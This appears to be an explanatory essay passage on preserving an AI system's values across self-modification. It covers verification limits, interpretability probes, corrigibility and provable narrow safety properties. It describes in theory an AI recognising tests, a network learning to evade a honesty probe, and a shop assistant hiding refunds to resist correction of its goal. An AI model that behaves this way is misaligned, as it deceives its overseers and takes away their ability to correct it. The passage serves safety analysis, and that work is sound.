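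Tětek and colleagues show that a slightly wrong utility function causes only a limited loss, but their limit assumes that the written function is nearly right in every situation. A missing value can make the function badly wrong in situations that the original never reached, and the limit is then too large to rule out a serious loss.

### Values in trained parameters

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent has a definite utility function. A system built on a trained network may have no such function that anyone can read. Some of what its creators want is in its written instructions, and the rest depends on billions of parameters. Nobody can point to the parameters that make the system ask before deleting a record. Its developers therefore can't verify the theorem's main condition, that the system judges changes to itself by its present goals.

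*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes an example in which Yudkowsky imagines a network trained to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones. If the training examples are all photographs of people, they don't determine whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. Two versions of the network could classify every photograph the same way and still classify the smiley differently.

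Developers can confirm that a modification did not change the parameters by comparing the files, though new notes or tools may still change the system's behaviour. If the system has retrained its network, the files will differ, and developers have to rely on two kinds of evidence.

One way to check whether a system has kept its values is to test its behaviour. But even a long run of passed tests is weak evidence about how the system will respond to requests designed by an attacker, or about how it will behave outside tests if it can recognise when it is being tested.

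Researchers can also examine what goes on inside the network. They can train a probe, a small program meant to detect something from the network's internal activity, such as whether it treats a statement as false. They can measure the probe's accuracy only on examples where they already know the answer. Retraining may also change how the network represents falsehood, so a probe that worked on the original network may fail on its successor. If developers penalise whatever the probe detects, the network may learn to avoid detection rather than to be honest.

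To prove that a successor is honest, developers would need a mathematical definition of honesty that applies to a network's parameters, and nobody has one. This is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem, which developers could get around by insisting on a successor that comes with a proof.

### Preserving mistakes

A method that preserves values perfectly also preserves any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its creators' attempts to correct a mistake in its utility function. Suppose the shop's assistant has the mistaken goal of high ratings. Judged by that goal, it expects a future worth 8 if nobody interferes and 5 if the manager corrects the goal. It would then give up as much as 3 to prevent the correction, for instance by hiding the refunds that would make the manager suspicious. It resists correction for the same reason that it refuses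 harmful modifications.

In 2015, Soares and others introduced the term corrigibility for a system's willingness to accept correction from its creators. Rewarding an assistant for accepting corrections does not reliably make it corrigible. If the reward is smaller than what the assistant loses by accepting a correction, it still resists. If the reward is larger, the assistant gains by provoking corrections, perhaps by misbehaving. If the two are equal, the assistant is indifferent and has no reason to accept even a tiny loss to keep the correction mechanism in its successors, so corrigibility may disappear in a later version.

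Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal suggests another approach, in which the system's goal is to do what its creators want and the written rules are only its best estimate of that. A correction then helps the system reach its goal. But Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes the utility function itself, a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. The goal of finding out and doing what the creators want therefore has to stay fixed while the estimate changes. Even then, a system that is wrongly certain of what its creators want will not learn from a correction.

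Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as a form of trust that the AI places in people, in which it is content to let them make their own decisions about it. Somebody has to specify which people, because if the AI accepts corrections from anyone, a clerk who gets hold of the manager's password could change its values.

Creators therefore have to decide how much to preserve the system's values and how much to preserve their own ability to change them. Keeping the ability to change them seems safer while creators are still finding mistakes in what they wrote, but it makes the system only as trustworthy as the people who control the corrections.

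### Narrower properties

People can verify narrower properties across any number of versions, even if they can't verify the creators' values as a whole. For example, developers might prove that the original version of an assistant never sends more than $500 without a manager's approval. A separate program, which the assistant can't change, then installs a successor only after checking, line by line, a proof that the successor follows the same rule. Every later version therefore follows the rule too.

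Löb's theorem doesn't prevent a checker from using proofs to verify self-modifying code, because the checker examines each finished proof and doesn't have to show in advance that future proofs will be correct. The method also works for systems that retrain themselves if, as in SEVerA, the proof covers the code around the model and holds for any model output.

The risk doesn't build up with each revision, as it does when checks sometimes miss a fault, but every version depends on the same assumptions. If the checker has a bug, or the assistant finds a way to send money without going through the verified code, the guarantee may fail for all of them.

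| What the shop wants | What it could prove for every version | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fair refunds | No refund above $500 goes out without a manager's approval | Whether the customer deserves the refund |
| Private customer records | No function returns a record to an account without permission | Whether somebody with permission misuses the record |
| Honest reports | Every report includes the complete test log, which a separate program writes | Whether the assistant's summary of the log is misleading |
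| Acceptance of correction | The stop command halts the assistant, and no version can change the code that handles it | Whether the assistant hides problems so that nobody gives the command |

The provable properties are about code, accounts and files, which developers can describe exactly. The open questions mostly depend on people, and the dispute over guaranteed safety is largely about whether anyone can model people well enough to prove more. The shop can still gain a lot from the narrower proofs. For example, a guaranteed stop command lets a manager who discovers that the assistant is dishonest stop it, even though the command can't make the assistant honest.
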